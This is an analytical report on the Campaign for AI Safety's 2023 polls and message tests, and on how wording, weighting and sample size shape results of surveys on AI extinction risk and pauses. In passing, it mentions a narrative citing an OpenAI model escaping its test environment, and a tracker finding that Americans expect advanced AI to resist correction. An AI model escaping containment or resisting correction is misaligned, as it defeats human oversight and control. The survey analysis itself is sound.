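# The Campaign for AI Safety's 2023 opinion polls and their use in advocacy

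## What was the Campaign for AI Safety, and what kinds of survey did it run?

The Campaign for AI Safety was a small Australian advocacy group that in 2023 called for a moratorium, either temporary or open-ended, on developing more capable AI systems. Its founder, Nik Samoylov, based this demand on the risk that AI will kill all humans, which campaigners call extinction risk, existential risk or x-risk. The group advertised on radio and billboards, wrote to government inquiries and surveyed the public in several countries. It used the surveys to give journalists and politicians figures on public worry and to help choose the wording of its own advertising.

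The year 2023 was unusually busy for the Campaign's cause. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter's signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who became a critic of the Campaign, recounts the episode in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. Samoylov wanted more than a six-month pause. In July, after the UN Security Council had discussed AI for the first time, Samoylov called for a proper moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) as soon as possible, and dismissed talk of "responsible AGI". On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted an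 international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which the Campaign treated as a chance to lobby governments and to protest.

The campaign had little money. One of Samoylov's 2023 newsletters, which a supporter reposted on the discussion site LessWrong as *An Update On The Campaign For AI Safety Dot Org*, reported $2,073.24 in the campaign account, less than the cost of a week's campaigning. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported having AUD 37.33 in the bank on 30 June, the end of the Australian financial year. Donations and paid memberships funded its work. It ran a test advertisement on two radio stations in Cairns, put up billboards in San Francisco and later in London, and made submissions to inquiries in Britain, Canada and Australia. It also held a competition for students to draft a moratorium treaty. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Samoylov, 2023) describes promoting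 the competition through Instagram and the Harvard Crimson's newsletter. It drew 43 entries. Samoylov's petition to the Australian parliament did less well, closing in July with 69 signatures.

### Who ran which survey

The Campaign used the word "research" for several different things, and the differences matter for how much weight a figure can bear.

A commissioned poll is a survey that an interested group pays a polling company to run, and the group usually has a say in the questions. For its main commissioned poll, the Campaign paid Roy Morgan, an established polling company, to ask about perceptions of AI in Australia.

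The Campaign ran a tracker, a survey that repeats the same questions at intervals, or waves, to measure change in how Americans saw extinction risk. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a second wave, from 27 and 28 August, describing the work as its own and naming no outside pollster. It also described a separate "perception check" in Taiwan as its own work and offered the results to paying subscribers.

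A message test is meant to find out which wording or argument persuades people most, not what they already think. Samoylov made message testing a personal project in the first half of 2023, and the Campaign ran these tests itself.

The Campaign's newsletters also included British figures from a poll it did not run. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) said that Control AI, another advocacy group, had produced the poll with the polling company YouGov.

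*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, counts 45 surveys as high-quality. Two surveys that the Campaign ran itself appear near the end of the page, among a handful whose quality AI Impacts was "uncertain" about, with a note that the Campaign was a "pro-caution advocacy organization". AI Impacts gives no reasons, so the listing is more a warning than evidence that the surveys were flawed. The warning is still fair, because an advocacy group that does its own fieldwork doesn't risk losing its reputation with other clients over a bad survey, as a polling company does.

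### Some survey terms

Weighting corrects a sample that does not look like the population. Suppose people over 55 make up 40% of adults but only 30% of those who answer. The pollster then gives each of their answers a weight of 40/30, or 1.33, and everyone else's a weight of 60/70, or 0.86. Verasight's 2026 American poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, lists age, ethnicity, sex, income, education, region and metropolitan status as the traits it matched. Weighting cannot correct for a trait missing from the list. If people who fear AI are more eager to fill in a survey about AI, matching on age and sex may still leave them overrepresented.

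The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that reflects chance in sampling. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters normally quote that case. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, has a stated margin of ±2.2%, which is what the formula yields. For the 1,481 Australians in the Roy Morgan poll it yields about 2.5 points. Verasight states ±2.8% for 1,690 people, where the formula would give 2.4. The likely reason is weighting: when some answers count for more than others, a sample behaves like a smaller one, in this case of roughly 1,225 people.

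All of this concerns only error due to chance. A badly worded question can produce misleading results even when a million people answer it and the margin of error is tiny.

One well-known problem with question wording is acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some of the people who agree that AI does more harm than good would also have agreed that it does more good than harm. Pollsters can detect this with a split ballot, which gives random parts of the sample different versions of a question. A gap between the answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. Both halves carry sampling error, so with 300 people in each half and answers near 50%, the gap has to exceed about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

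### The message tests

Samoylov wanted to produce a handbook on how to communicate extinction risk and argue for a moratorium. The Campaign tested narratives, meaning short arguments that might convince people a moratorium was necessary, and Samoylov invited supporters to write their own and add them to the survey. The Campaign also tested billboards. Samoylov's newsletter linked to the billboard results without summarising them, and the Campaign's summaries of its other tests are only a few lines each, so there is little record of what it learned. Samoylov assessed the radio advertisement just by listening to it, and concluded that it should mention AI several times for people who tuned in halfway through.

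Based on a round of research in June 2023, the Campaign advised anyone making its case to create urgency about the danger, explain why advanced AI would be uncontrollable, and encourage optimism about international cooperation. Optimism matters as well as fear because people who are asked to support a treaty need to believe that countries can agree on one.

The fullest surviving result concerns the phrase "God-like AI", which had done poorly in an earlier test, especially with older people. In about June, the Campaign for AI Safety retested it against alternatives on two measures, which it called agreeableness and concern. Respondents presumably saw each phrase inside a statement. "Uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" raised more concern than "God-like AI" but won less agreement. "Superintelligent AI species" won more agreement but raised less concern, as did a longer phrase comparing the gap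 between AI and humans to the one between adults and two-year-olds. No alternative with a similar meaning beat "God-like AI" on both measures, and the Campaign settled on it as "a decent working term", particularly for younger audiences.

It also reported that the spelling "godlike AI" did better than "God-like AI". Readers should be cautious about this result, because the two spellings differ only by a capital letter and a hyphen, and the Campaign published the ranking without sample sizes or percentages. The capital G may have put off religious respondents, but the difference could also be due to chance, since comparing more phrases makes it more likely that one comes out ahead by luck.

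These scores measure agreement and concern while the respondent is still looking at the phrase, not whether the respondent later acts. In *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?*, posted in April 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use calculation to decide how to do good, Kyriacos (2023) asked whether anyone was testing such messages and listed what the tests might measure: whether people remember a message and know who sent it, whether it gets them to act, whether they like it, whether it catches their attention, and what they associate with it. To show convincingly that a narrative persuaded people, the Campaign would have needed to compare support for a moratorium among people who had read it with support among similar people who had not, and preferably to ask again some weeks later. Its published summary of the "godlike AI" test contains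 no such comparison.

One finding about political parties is available only secondhand. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a newsletter item summarising two articles by Weiss-Blatt, reports that "dangerous AI" resonated more with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" worked better for Democrats. The item covers both the Campaign and the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that ran similar tests, but does not make clear which of them found this or give any numbers. The finding is plausible, but splitting a sample by party produces smaller groups, which brings back the 8-point problem.

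Later message tests have moved away from choosing a frightening noun. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested their own messages to check this. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of tests, held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so the researcher can see how they react to each sentence. Engagious found one narrative in favour of safety guardrails that worked with all four groups. It starts with present troubles such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, goes on to an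 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and only then turns to the future. These were focus groups, which show how people react but are poor for estimating how many react that way. Still, if Engagious is right, a campaigner may not need separate vocabularies for Republicans and Democrats.

### The charge of engineering panic

Weiss-Blatt published the two articles, titled *The AI Panic Campaign*, in October 2023. According to Ben's Bites, which warned readers that it was relaying one person's point of view, Weiss-Blatt accused the Campaign and similar groups of manipulating public opinion. In this account, the groups tested narratives to find the ones that best convinced people AI would cause human extinction, and tailored them by age, sex and politics. After inflating the threat in the media, they allegedly asked governments for severe restrictions, such as a ban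 on training AI systems above a certain amount of computing power.

The Campaign responded in its newsletter that month, accusing Weiss-Blatt of "cherry-picking screenshots" from its website to support a contrived narrative. It said that because of the articles, more people now knew about its work, "even if ill-informed".

The reply does not refute the central fact that the Campaign tested which words raised concern. The Campaign had never hidden this, having announced the tests, published results and asked the public for material. The two sides disagree about whether such testing is illegitimate, and the tests cannot settle which side is right about AI. Someone who thinks extinction risk is a fringe fantasy will see a search for the most effective way to spread a falsehood, while someone who thinks the risk is real will see an attempt to explain it in words people understand.

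The results count against the cruder version of Weiss-Blatt's charge, because "killer AI" raised more concern than "godlike AI" and the Campaign did not adopt it. But the reason the Campaign gave was that fewer people agreed with the phrase, not that it was inaccurate. Weiss-Blatt's criticism is strongest on this point, because a procedure that scores phrases on agreement and concern will favour an exaggeration over a careful statement whenever the exaggeration scores higher, even if the people running it are sincere.

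Weiss-Blatt's wider argument fits the Campaign less well. In the Techdirt article, which does not mention the Campaign, Weiss-Blatt describes a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that effective altruist funders had supplied with half a billion dollars. A group with AUD 37.33 in the bank was at most a very small part of any such machine. The Campaign may have had a rich donor and already spent the money, but its repeated appeals for help buying London advertisements make this unlikely.

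### Whether to address the public at all

People who shared the Campaign's fears worried instead about whether its outreach was wise. The supporter who reposted Samoylov's newsletter added that the question of whether anyone should be doing mass outreach on AI safety "is over", because it was already happening. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who liked the narrative testing objected that the question was far from over, and that clumsy outreach could significantly harm later efforts. The supporter answered that perhaps a few months were left to secure a pause, and that hesitation could be lethal. On LessWrong, another reader argued that people who have started something can stop, and that even if they could not, others would still want to know whether to put more resources into it. Under a later newsletter, one commenter called the Campaign's approach possibly among the best available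 routes to AI safety, but guessed that most people on the forum would disagree.

Events have largely borne out the supporter's view, though the objection was logically sound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a recent drive by some in AI safety to convince the general public that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation. One participant, Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that the field now had plenty of research but lacked people to explain it. In Australia the work continues under the name of PauseAI, the protest movement whose demonstrations the Campaign used to advertise. Its local volunteers reported in March 2026 that they had contacted three politicians about existential risk.

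## What did the polls find in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom?

### Australia in August 2023

Roy Morgan surveyed 1,481 Australians aged 16 and over by text message between 9 and 11 August 2023. It weighted their answers and published the results later that month in *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems than it solves* (2023).

Roy Morgan first asked half the sample whether they agreed or disagreed that, overall, AI "creates more problems than it solves", and gave the other half the inverse statement, that AI solves more problems than it creates. It then asked people to explain their answer in their own words, and finally whether they believed AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". The headline figure evidently combines the two halves, counting people as sceptics if they agreed with the negative statement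 or disagreed with the positive one. On that count, 57% of Australians thought AI creates more problems than it solves and 43% thought the opposite. On the extinction question, 20% said yes and 80% said no.

Most of the 57% of Australians who thought AI creates more problems than it solves had something other than extinction in mind. Among them, 28% saw a risk of extinction within twenty years, compared with 10% of everyone else. About 16% of Australians therefore held both views, while 41% thought AI creates more problems than it solves but saw no such risk. Another 4% saw such a risk but thought AI solves more problems than it creates.

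Their explanations support this. Job losses were the most common reason, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse. One person complained that AI "takes away jobs from those who have built their skills around writing". Another blamed how people use and regulate AI, and compared AI to nuclear technology, guns and knives. None of the nine answers that Roy Morgan quotes from this group mentions extinction, though nine selected answers can't show how rare the idea was. People on the other side mostly said that AI could improve society, that it is beneficial when people use it correctly, or that the pros outweigh the cons. Some of them also wanted controls and regulation.

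By contrast, in another Australian survey, by Ready Research, 64% of respondents wanted the government to focus on catastrophic outcomes and only 25% on job losses, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by the protest movement PauseAI. Presumably these respondents chose from options, whereas Roy Morgan's respondents had to come up with a reason themselves. If so, the results are compatible, because jobs come to mind first but many people will rank catastrophe higher once somebody mentions it.

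### How precise the Australian figures are

The margin of error is 2.5 points for the 57% figure and about 2 points for the 20% figure. The true uncertainty is larger, and Roy Morgan itself tells readers to allow for design effects such as weighting. If weighting reduced this poll's precision as much as it apparently reduced that of Verasight's American poll, the margins would be about 3 and 2.4 points.

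Weighting also seems to have changed the result. Roy Morgan summarises the reasons given by 903 people who thought AI creates more problems and 578 who did not, or 61% to 39%. If these are raw counts, as they appear to be, weighting lowered the sceptics' share by four points, probably because groups that tend to be sceptical, such as women and older people, had replied in greater numbers. Roy Morgan was right to correct for this, but the correction was larger than the margin of error, which shows how unbalanced the replies were. They may also have been unbalanced in ways that Roy Morgan could not correct, such as in how eager people were to answer a text message about AI.

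The differences by sex and age are large enough to take seriously. Women were more sceptical than men, by 62% to 52%, and with roughly 740 people of each sex, chance would explain a gap of only about 5 points. Among people aged 50 to 64, 65% thought AI creates more problems, as did 64% of those over 65, compared with 51% of those under 35. Roy Morgan also described people in regional and rural areas as more sceptical than those in the capital cities, but the figures were 61% and 56%, and only about a third of Australians live outside the capitals, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

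In Tasmania, 37% of respondents saw a risk of extinction, nearly twice the national figure, but this is the poll's least reliable result. About 2% of Australians live in Tasmania, so a proportional sample would include only about 30 Tasmanians, and the margin of error would be around 17 points.

### Australia again in October 2025

Roy Morgan repeated both questions between 2 and 4 October 2025 in a survey of 3,543 people aged 18 and over. Its report on the results, *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), does not mention the Campaign.

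| | August 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates more problems than it solves | 57% | 65% |
| – women | 62% | 69% |
| – men | 52% | 61% |
| – regional areas | 61% | 69% |
| – capital cities (2023), urban areas (2025) | 56% | 63% |
| AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades | 20% | 25% |

Neither increase is likely to be due to chance. With samples of these sizes, chance could produce changes of about 3 points on the first question and 2.5 on the second, or roughly 4 and 3.5 with a generous allowance for weighting.

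The change in the age base doesn't explain the increases either. People aged 16 and 17 make up about 3% of Australians over 15. Even if all of them had thought in 2023 that AI solves more problems than it creates, leaving them out would have raised the 57% to just under 59%, well short of 65%. The same calculation raises the 20% to less than 21%. A better reason for caution is that in 2025 Roy Morgan inserted two questions about AI in people's own lives before the extinction question, which may have affected the answers.

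Younger adults' views changed the most. In 2025 the least sceptical age group was 35 to 49, at 62%, so scepticism among people under 35 had risen from 51% to at least 62% in two years. People aged 25 to 34 were now the most worried about extinction, at 32%, while the figure for those aged 50 to 64 was unchanged at 25%. In Tasmania the figure fell from 37% to 15%, the lowest of any state, even though worry rose in the rest of the country. This is probably because one or both Tasmanian samples were too small.

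The reasons had changed too. Roy Morgan found that 20% of the explanations for scepticism concerned the loss of critical thinking and creativity, 19% inaccurate answers, 18% the environment and 17% misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Job losses, the top reason in 2023, came fifth with 14%. Some of the change may come from sorting the answers into different categories, but the complaints about inaccuracy seem to come from people who had used the products. One respondent called AI "a trainee office junior" whose work needs checking.

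The new questions were about whether AI creates or solves more problems "for you personally". Scepticism was slightly lower than on the general question, at 61% overall, 55% among men and 66% among women. Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, gave the personal figure as 69% in the same release, almost certainly by mistake, since 69% was the figure for women on the general question.

### The United States

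The earliest American poll linked to Samoylov dates from spring 2023. In April, YouGov published two polls of its own on whether AI would end the human race, and noted that a company called Conjointly had asked the same question and got similar results. YouGov gave no figures for the Conjointly poll and did not mention the Campaign, but the poll came from Samoylov's own firm. Conjointly's website, *All-in-one survey research platform*, lists Samoylov as the founder, and in *Campaign for AI Safety*, the post that launched the group, Samoylov mentioned running a market research company. It is unclear whether Conjointly ran the poll for the Campaign.

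YouGov's results are the best available guide to what Conjointly found. YouGov asked people how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. For the second, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov changed the questions leading up to this one and let people say that such an end was impossible, which 10% did. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in both polls.

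The second poll also covered eight other ways humanity might end. Americans were more concerned about nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). AI came fifth, a little ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%).

The American figure of 46% and the Australian figure of 20% can't be compared directly because the questions are too different. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility without believing that AI presents a risk in the next twenty years. A closer comparison is a survey from the same month by the research group Rethink Priorities, listed in AI Impacts' catalogue. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. The Australian 20% for two decades is near the top of that range, as one would expect from a question that mentions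 only "a risk".

The countries differed more clearly by age. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and older. Roy Morgan's 2023 Australian poll showed no such decline with age, and the group that stood out on extinction was 50 to 64. By 2025, the Australian pattern was closer to the American one, with adults aged 25 to 34 the most worried and those over 65 the least. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year.

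### The American tracker

The Campaign's own American tracker is much harder to assess. In September 2023 the Campaign announced the results of its August wave in a single sentence. It said that perception of extinction risk had "remained steady" and that more Americans seemed to agree that advanced AI would resist attempts to correct it and that artificial general intelligence was near. The announcement has no percentages, sample size or question wording. It is also unclear when the first wave took place. The Campaign reported no wave in its July and August newsletters. Its June newsletter announced new research on public opinion about AI safety but did not name a country.

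Without these details, even "steady" is hard to interpret. If the Campaign asked 1,000 people in each wave, the share of worried Americans could appear to move by 4 points by chance, and a real 4-point change could go unnoticed. The two increases are hard to interpret for the same reason, and the Campaign itself was tentative about them.

Other polling makes the claim of steadiness plausible, at least for the months just before. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 Americans in April 2023 and about 2,400 in June, asking how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. The figures in the AI Impacts catalogue add up to 29% who worried at least a fair amount in April and 32% in June, a difference barely larger than chance would produce. However, these surveys measured worry about AI in general, and no comparable polling supports the Campaign's other two findings.

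### The United Kingdom

The Campaign publicised one British poll, which YouGov carried out for Control AI on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The Campaign does not appear to have run a British poll of its own.

Control AI published the British results on 25 October in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). Unlike Roy Morgan's poll, this one was mostly about policy, and every proposal in it had majority support. The most popular was a ban on deepfakes (86% in favour, 5% against), followed by legal liability for technology companies whose products cause harm (79% in favour) and a global watchdog to regulate AI (78% in favour, 8% against). Support was lower for the measures closest to a moratorium. An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI had 60% support, and 57% wanted to slow the increase in AI capabilities, with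 24% against.

Some questions were quite technical. Most respondents (74%) agreed that companies should have to register large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, while 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. On regulating the creation of models as well as their release, 71% agreed, 9% disagreed and 20% didn't know.

Views differed little by party. AI was an important policy issue for 63% of Conservative voters and 73% of Labour voters, and around four in five supporters of each of the three main parties had little or no trust in technology chief executives. The treaty was slightly more popular with people who had voted to leave the European Union (69%) than with those who had voted to remain (60%). Overall support was also 60%, so people who had not voted in the referendum must have been considerably less supportive, unless one of the figures is wrong. Control AI does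 misdate the referendum, giving 2017 instead of 2016.

The Campaign for AI Safety gave a partly inaccurate account of these results in its October newsletter. It wrote that 74% "believe preventing AI from exceeding human capabilities is crucial". According to Control AI, 74% agreed that public policy should have the goal of preventing AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities. Someone who would accept superhuman AI in thirty years but not in three could agree with that. Control AI reports that 60% wanted policy to prevent superhuman AI outright, which is closer to the opinion the Campaign attributed to 74%. The Campaign also changed "a goal" into something "crucial", and wrote of "growing" support for strict regulation, which a single poll cannot show. It correctly reported that 60% supported a global ban.

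PauseAI kept the word "quickly" in its own list, which gives 74% as the share of Britons who want the government to prevent superhuman AI from quickly being created. The same list includes American figures from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution. 70% of Americans supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities, with 14% opposed, but only 49% supported a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI, with 20% opposed. In both countries, then, a sizeable group wanted to slow the arrival of superhuman AI but did not endorse an international ban.

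## How far does the wording of the questions explain the answers?

Nobody seems to have published a critique of the wording of Roy Morgan's 2023 poll, so the faults described below come from reading the questionnaire. Critics did object to American polling about an AI pause. Those polls are also a better test of how much wording matters, because several pollsters asked Americans nearly the same question within four months.

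### More problems or fewer

Roy Morgan reversed its first statement, that AI creates more problems than it solves, for half the sample. To see what this achieves, imagine 1,000 respondents, 200 of whom agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Of the other 800, 60% think AI creates more problems. With 500 people in each half, the answers would look like this:

| | Half told "more problems" | Half told "solves more" |
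|---|---|---|
| People who agree with anything | 100 agree | 100 agree |
| Real sceptics | 240 agree | 240 disagree |
| Real optimists | 160 disagree | 160 agree |
| Apparent sceptics | 340 of 500 (68%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

A pollster who used only the negative statement would report that 68% were sceptical, and one who used only the positive statement would report 48%. The average is 58%, close to the 60% among people who gave real answers. It falls slightly short because averaging counts half of the people who agree with anything as sceptical and half as not, which pulls the result towards 50%. If acquiescence bias affected Roy Morgan's 57%, it probably made Australians look a little less sceptical than they were.

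Reversing the statement for half the sample does not separate people in the middle from sceptics and optimists. Roy Morgan's published results divide the whole sample between those two groups, with no "don't know" or "about the same" category. Someone who thinks AI creates about as many problems as it solves ought to disagree with both statements, and so would be counted as an optimist in one half of the sample and a sceptic in the other. If everyone in the middle answered this way, the 57% would be the real sceptics plus half of the middle. Australians could have been 37% sceptical, 23% optimistic and 40% in between, and the result would still have been 57% to 43%.

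The share of people who think AI's benefits and risks are about equal can be large. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two about equal. In the United States, Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 46% expected equal good and harm from AI. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, put the figure at 19%. If the Australian share was somewhere between those two American figures, the real sceptics were between 34% and 48% of the population. They would still have outnumbered the optimists by 14 points, but would not have been a majority.

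The two American surveys also differed in how many respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, with 9% in Monmouth's poll and 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Elsey and Moss were unsure why. They noted that Monmouth's poll had a smaller sample and fewer answer options, and that it described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may make people picture something hostile.

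People also differ in what they consider when they judge AI. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research firm Second Raven, asked 500 Americans in October 2025 whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had considered. Those who had considered only the effects on individuals agreed by 62% to 10%, while those who had also considered society disagreed by 39% to 31%. Roy Morgan's word "overall" presumably leads people to consider society, but when Roy Morgan asked in 2025 about problems "for you personally", scepticism was only four points lower. One explanation is that respondents wanted to be consistent with the answer they had just given to the general question. Another is that Second Raven did not assign people what to consider, so its groups may differ because people who dislike AI are more inclined to bring up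 society.

### A risk of extinction

Roy Morgan asked all respondents whether they believed AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and did not reverse the wording for any of them. People who say yes to any question would therefore have inflated the result, and they make up a larger share of the yes answers when the result is small. If they were 5% of respondents, they would account for a quarter of the 20% who said yes.

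Small percentages on such questions need careful interpretation in any case. In April 2023, YouGov found that 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists three surveys in which 6%, 10% and 22% of people thought AI was already smarter than humans.

Roy Morgan's own results limit how many of the 20% who said yes to extinction could have been people who agree with anything. In the half of the sample given the statement that AI solves more problems, such people would have agreed with it and then said yes to extinction. Only about 4% of all respondents gave both answers. The other half should have contained roughly as many such people, so they can't have been much more than 8% or 9% of the total. At least 11 of the 20 points must have come from people who were responding to the question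 itself.

It is less clear what the people who said yes meant. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can say yes because 1% is a risk, or no because 1% is close to nothing. Others who said yes may have expected extinction, which is how the trade magazine B&T interpreted the answer in a headline saying that 20% "Think It'll Lead To Human Extinction".

Surveys in which people give a number do not resolve this. In AI Impacts' catalogue, the median American estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 1% within a century in one survey and 15% by 2100 in another. Public First, which ran the first survey, offered six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest, and that may have steered people towards a low answer. AI Impacts argues that real beliefs must be much lower than 15%, because people consider several other threats more serious. Both medians are still above zero, so if Australians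 thought like Americans and took "a risk" literally, far more than 20% of them might have said yes, even allowing for the shorter period. Most of those who said no probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about.

American pollsters had a similar problem with the word "concerned". Elsey and Moss pointed out that people who told YouGov how concerned they were about AI ending the human race could have been reporting how likely they thought it was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Elsey and Moss asked about likelihood and everyday worry separately.

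The order of Roy Morgan's questions may have mattered too. Respondents explained their view of AI in their own words just before the extinction question, so they had just been thinking about its harms, such as job losses, or its benefits, such as medical uses. This could have widened the gap between sceptics and optimists on extinction (28% against 10%) without changing the overall figure much.

YouGov's polling gives some evidence that question order did not raise concern about extinction. YouGov first asked about extinction after a question on a pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and concern was no lower in its second poll, which dropped that lead-in. But YouGov made several other changes at the same time, which may have offset any effect of dropping it.

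Early in the second poll, before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since nuclear extinction is one way for the human race to end, but naming a cause seems to make the possibility more vivid. Roy Morgan named only one cause, AI.

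### Asking about a pause

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, "citing fears". Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause, 41% of them strongly if the published figures run in the usual order, and 13% opposed it. Peter Wildeford, who later reviewed the Rethink Priorities report, called YouGov highly reputable but objected that the question mentioned supporters of a pause and no opponents, which would push people towards saying yes.

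Someone answered this objection by quoting YouGov's unchanged result on extinction. That result doesn't answer it, because a preamble could raise support for a pause without changing how people feel about extinction. But YouGov had also tested the pause question itself. Between 7 and 11 April, it randomly gave 1,000 people one of three versions: the original, a plain question with no arguments, or the original plus critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

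Other pollsters asked about a pause over the next few months. Elsey and Moss told people that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and briefly gave the view of others who did not. The AI Policy Institute had YouGov ask 1,001 voters about a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". YouGov asked about a six-month pause again in June, according to AI Impacts. The last column below leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

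| Pollster and date (2023) | Wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Leaders who want a pause | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Leaders who want a pause | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Leaders and their critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders and others who disagree | 51% | 25% | 67% |
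| YouGov, June | Six-month pause | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July | "Legally enforced" pause | 49% | 25% | 66% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried, but its experiment was too small to fully support that conclusion. Only about 333 people saw each version, so chance could produce a gap of 7 or 8 points between two versions. The version with the one-sided preamble got 4 points more support than the plain question. That is consistent with Wildeford's objection, but also with no effect or an effect of about 11 points.

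More surprisingly, support under the original wording fell from 69% to 61% within about a week. That difference is larger than the one between any two versions in YouGov's experiment, and larger than chance would easily explain. The wording can't be the reason, because it was the same both times. News coverage of the letter may have faded. YouGov had also changed the preceding questions and interviewed adult citizens instead of all adults. Any of these could explain the drop.

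Elsey and Moss found lower support, at 51%, and suggested that their more neutral framing might explain it. This is plausible, but YouGov's version with both sides got 60%. Elsey and Moss also drew their respondents from a different panel of online volunteers, used a statistical model to estimate national opinion, and recorded 20% as neutral, so their lower figure is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Of the 112 studies for which they had the information, 43% had recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments to make the sample representative.

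The closest comparison is between YouGov's June poll and the one it ran for the AI Policy Institute six weeks later. Support was 7 points lower in the second, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce. The words "legally enforced" may well explain the drop, since some people who like the idea of a voluntary pause may not want the government to impose one. But the second poll also covered voters rather than all adults, and its question did not limit the pause to six months. The institute deserves credit, as an advocacy group, for publishing the lowest support in the table.

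The same people answered other questions in the institute's July poll very differently. According to AI Impacts, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, 72% wanted to slow development and deployment, and 82% preferred to "go slowly and deliberately" over speeding up. Support therefore ranged from 49% to 82%, largely because the questions proposed different things. Going slowly, for example, does not commit anyone to a specific action. By contrast, when Public First asked Americans in March about banning new AI research, 24% called it a good idea and 48% a bad one.

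### What the alternative is

All the pause questions in the table asked people to support or oppose one proposal, without saying what would happen otherwise. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support can depend on the alternative. In June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. One option was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

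Support for a ban fell by 42 points when the question offered a better alternative. If the same people answered both questions, the earlier one may have influenced their answers to the later one, but hardly by that much. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with guardrails, though the ban was worded identically. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a wish for a ban. Many people who supported a pause in 2023 may likewise have been rejecting a lack of rules, when American law had few rules for advanced AI and the pollsters offered no others.

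In the same 2026 survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In practice this is similar to the ban that only 21% chose over mandatory standards. But "smarter than humans" sounds more alarming than "more powerful than today's", and the 82% were agreeing with a statement that had no alternative beside it. Supporters and opponents of a moratorium could therefore both quote the survey accurately to support their positions.

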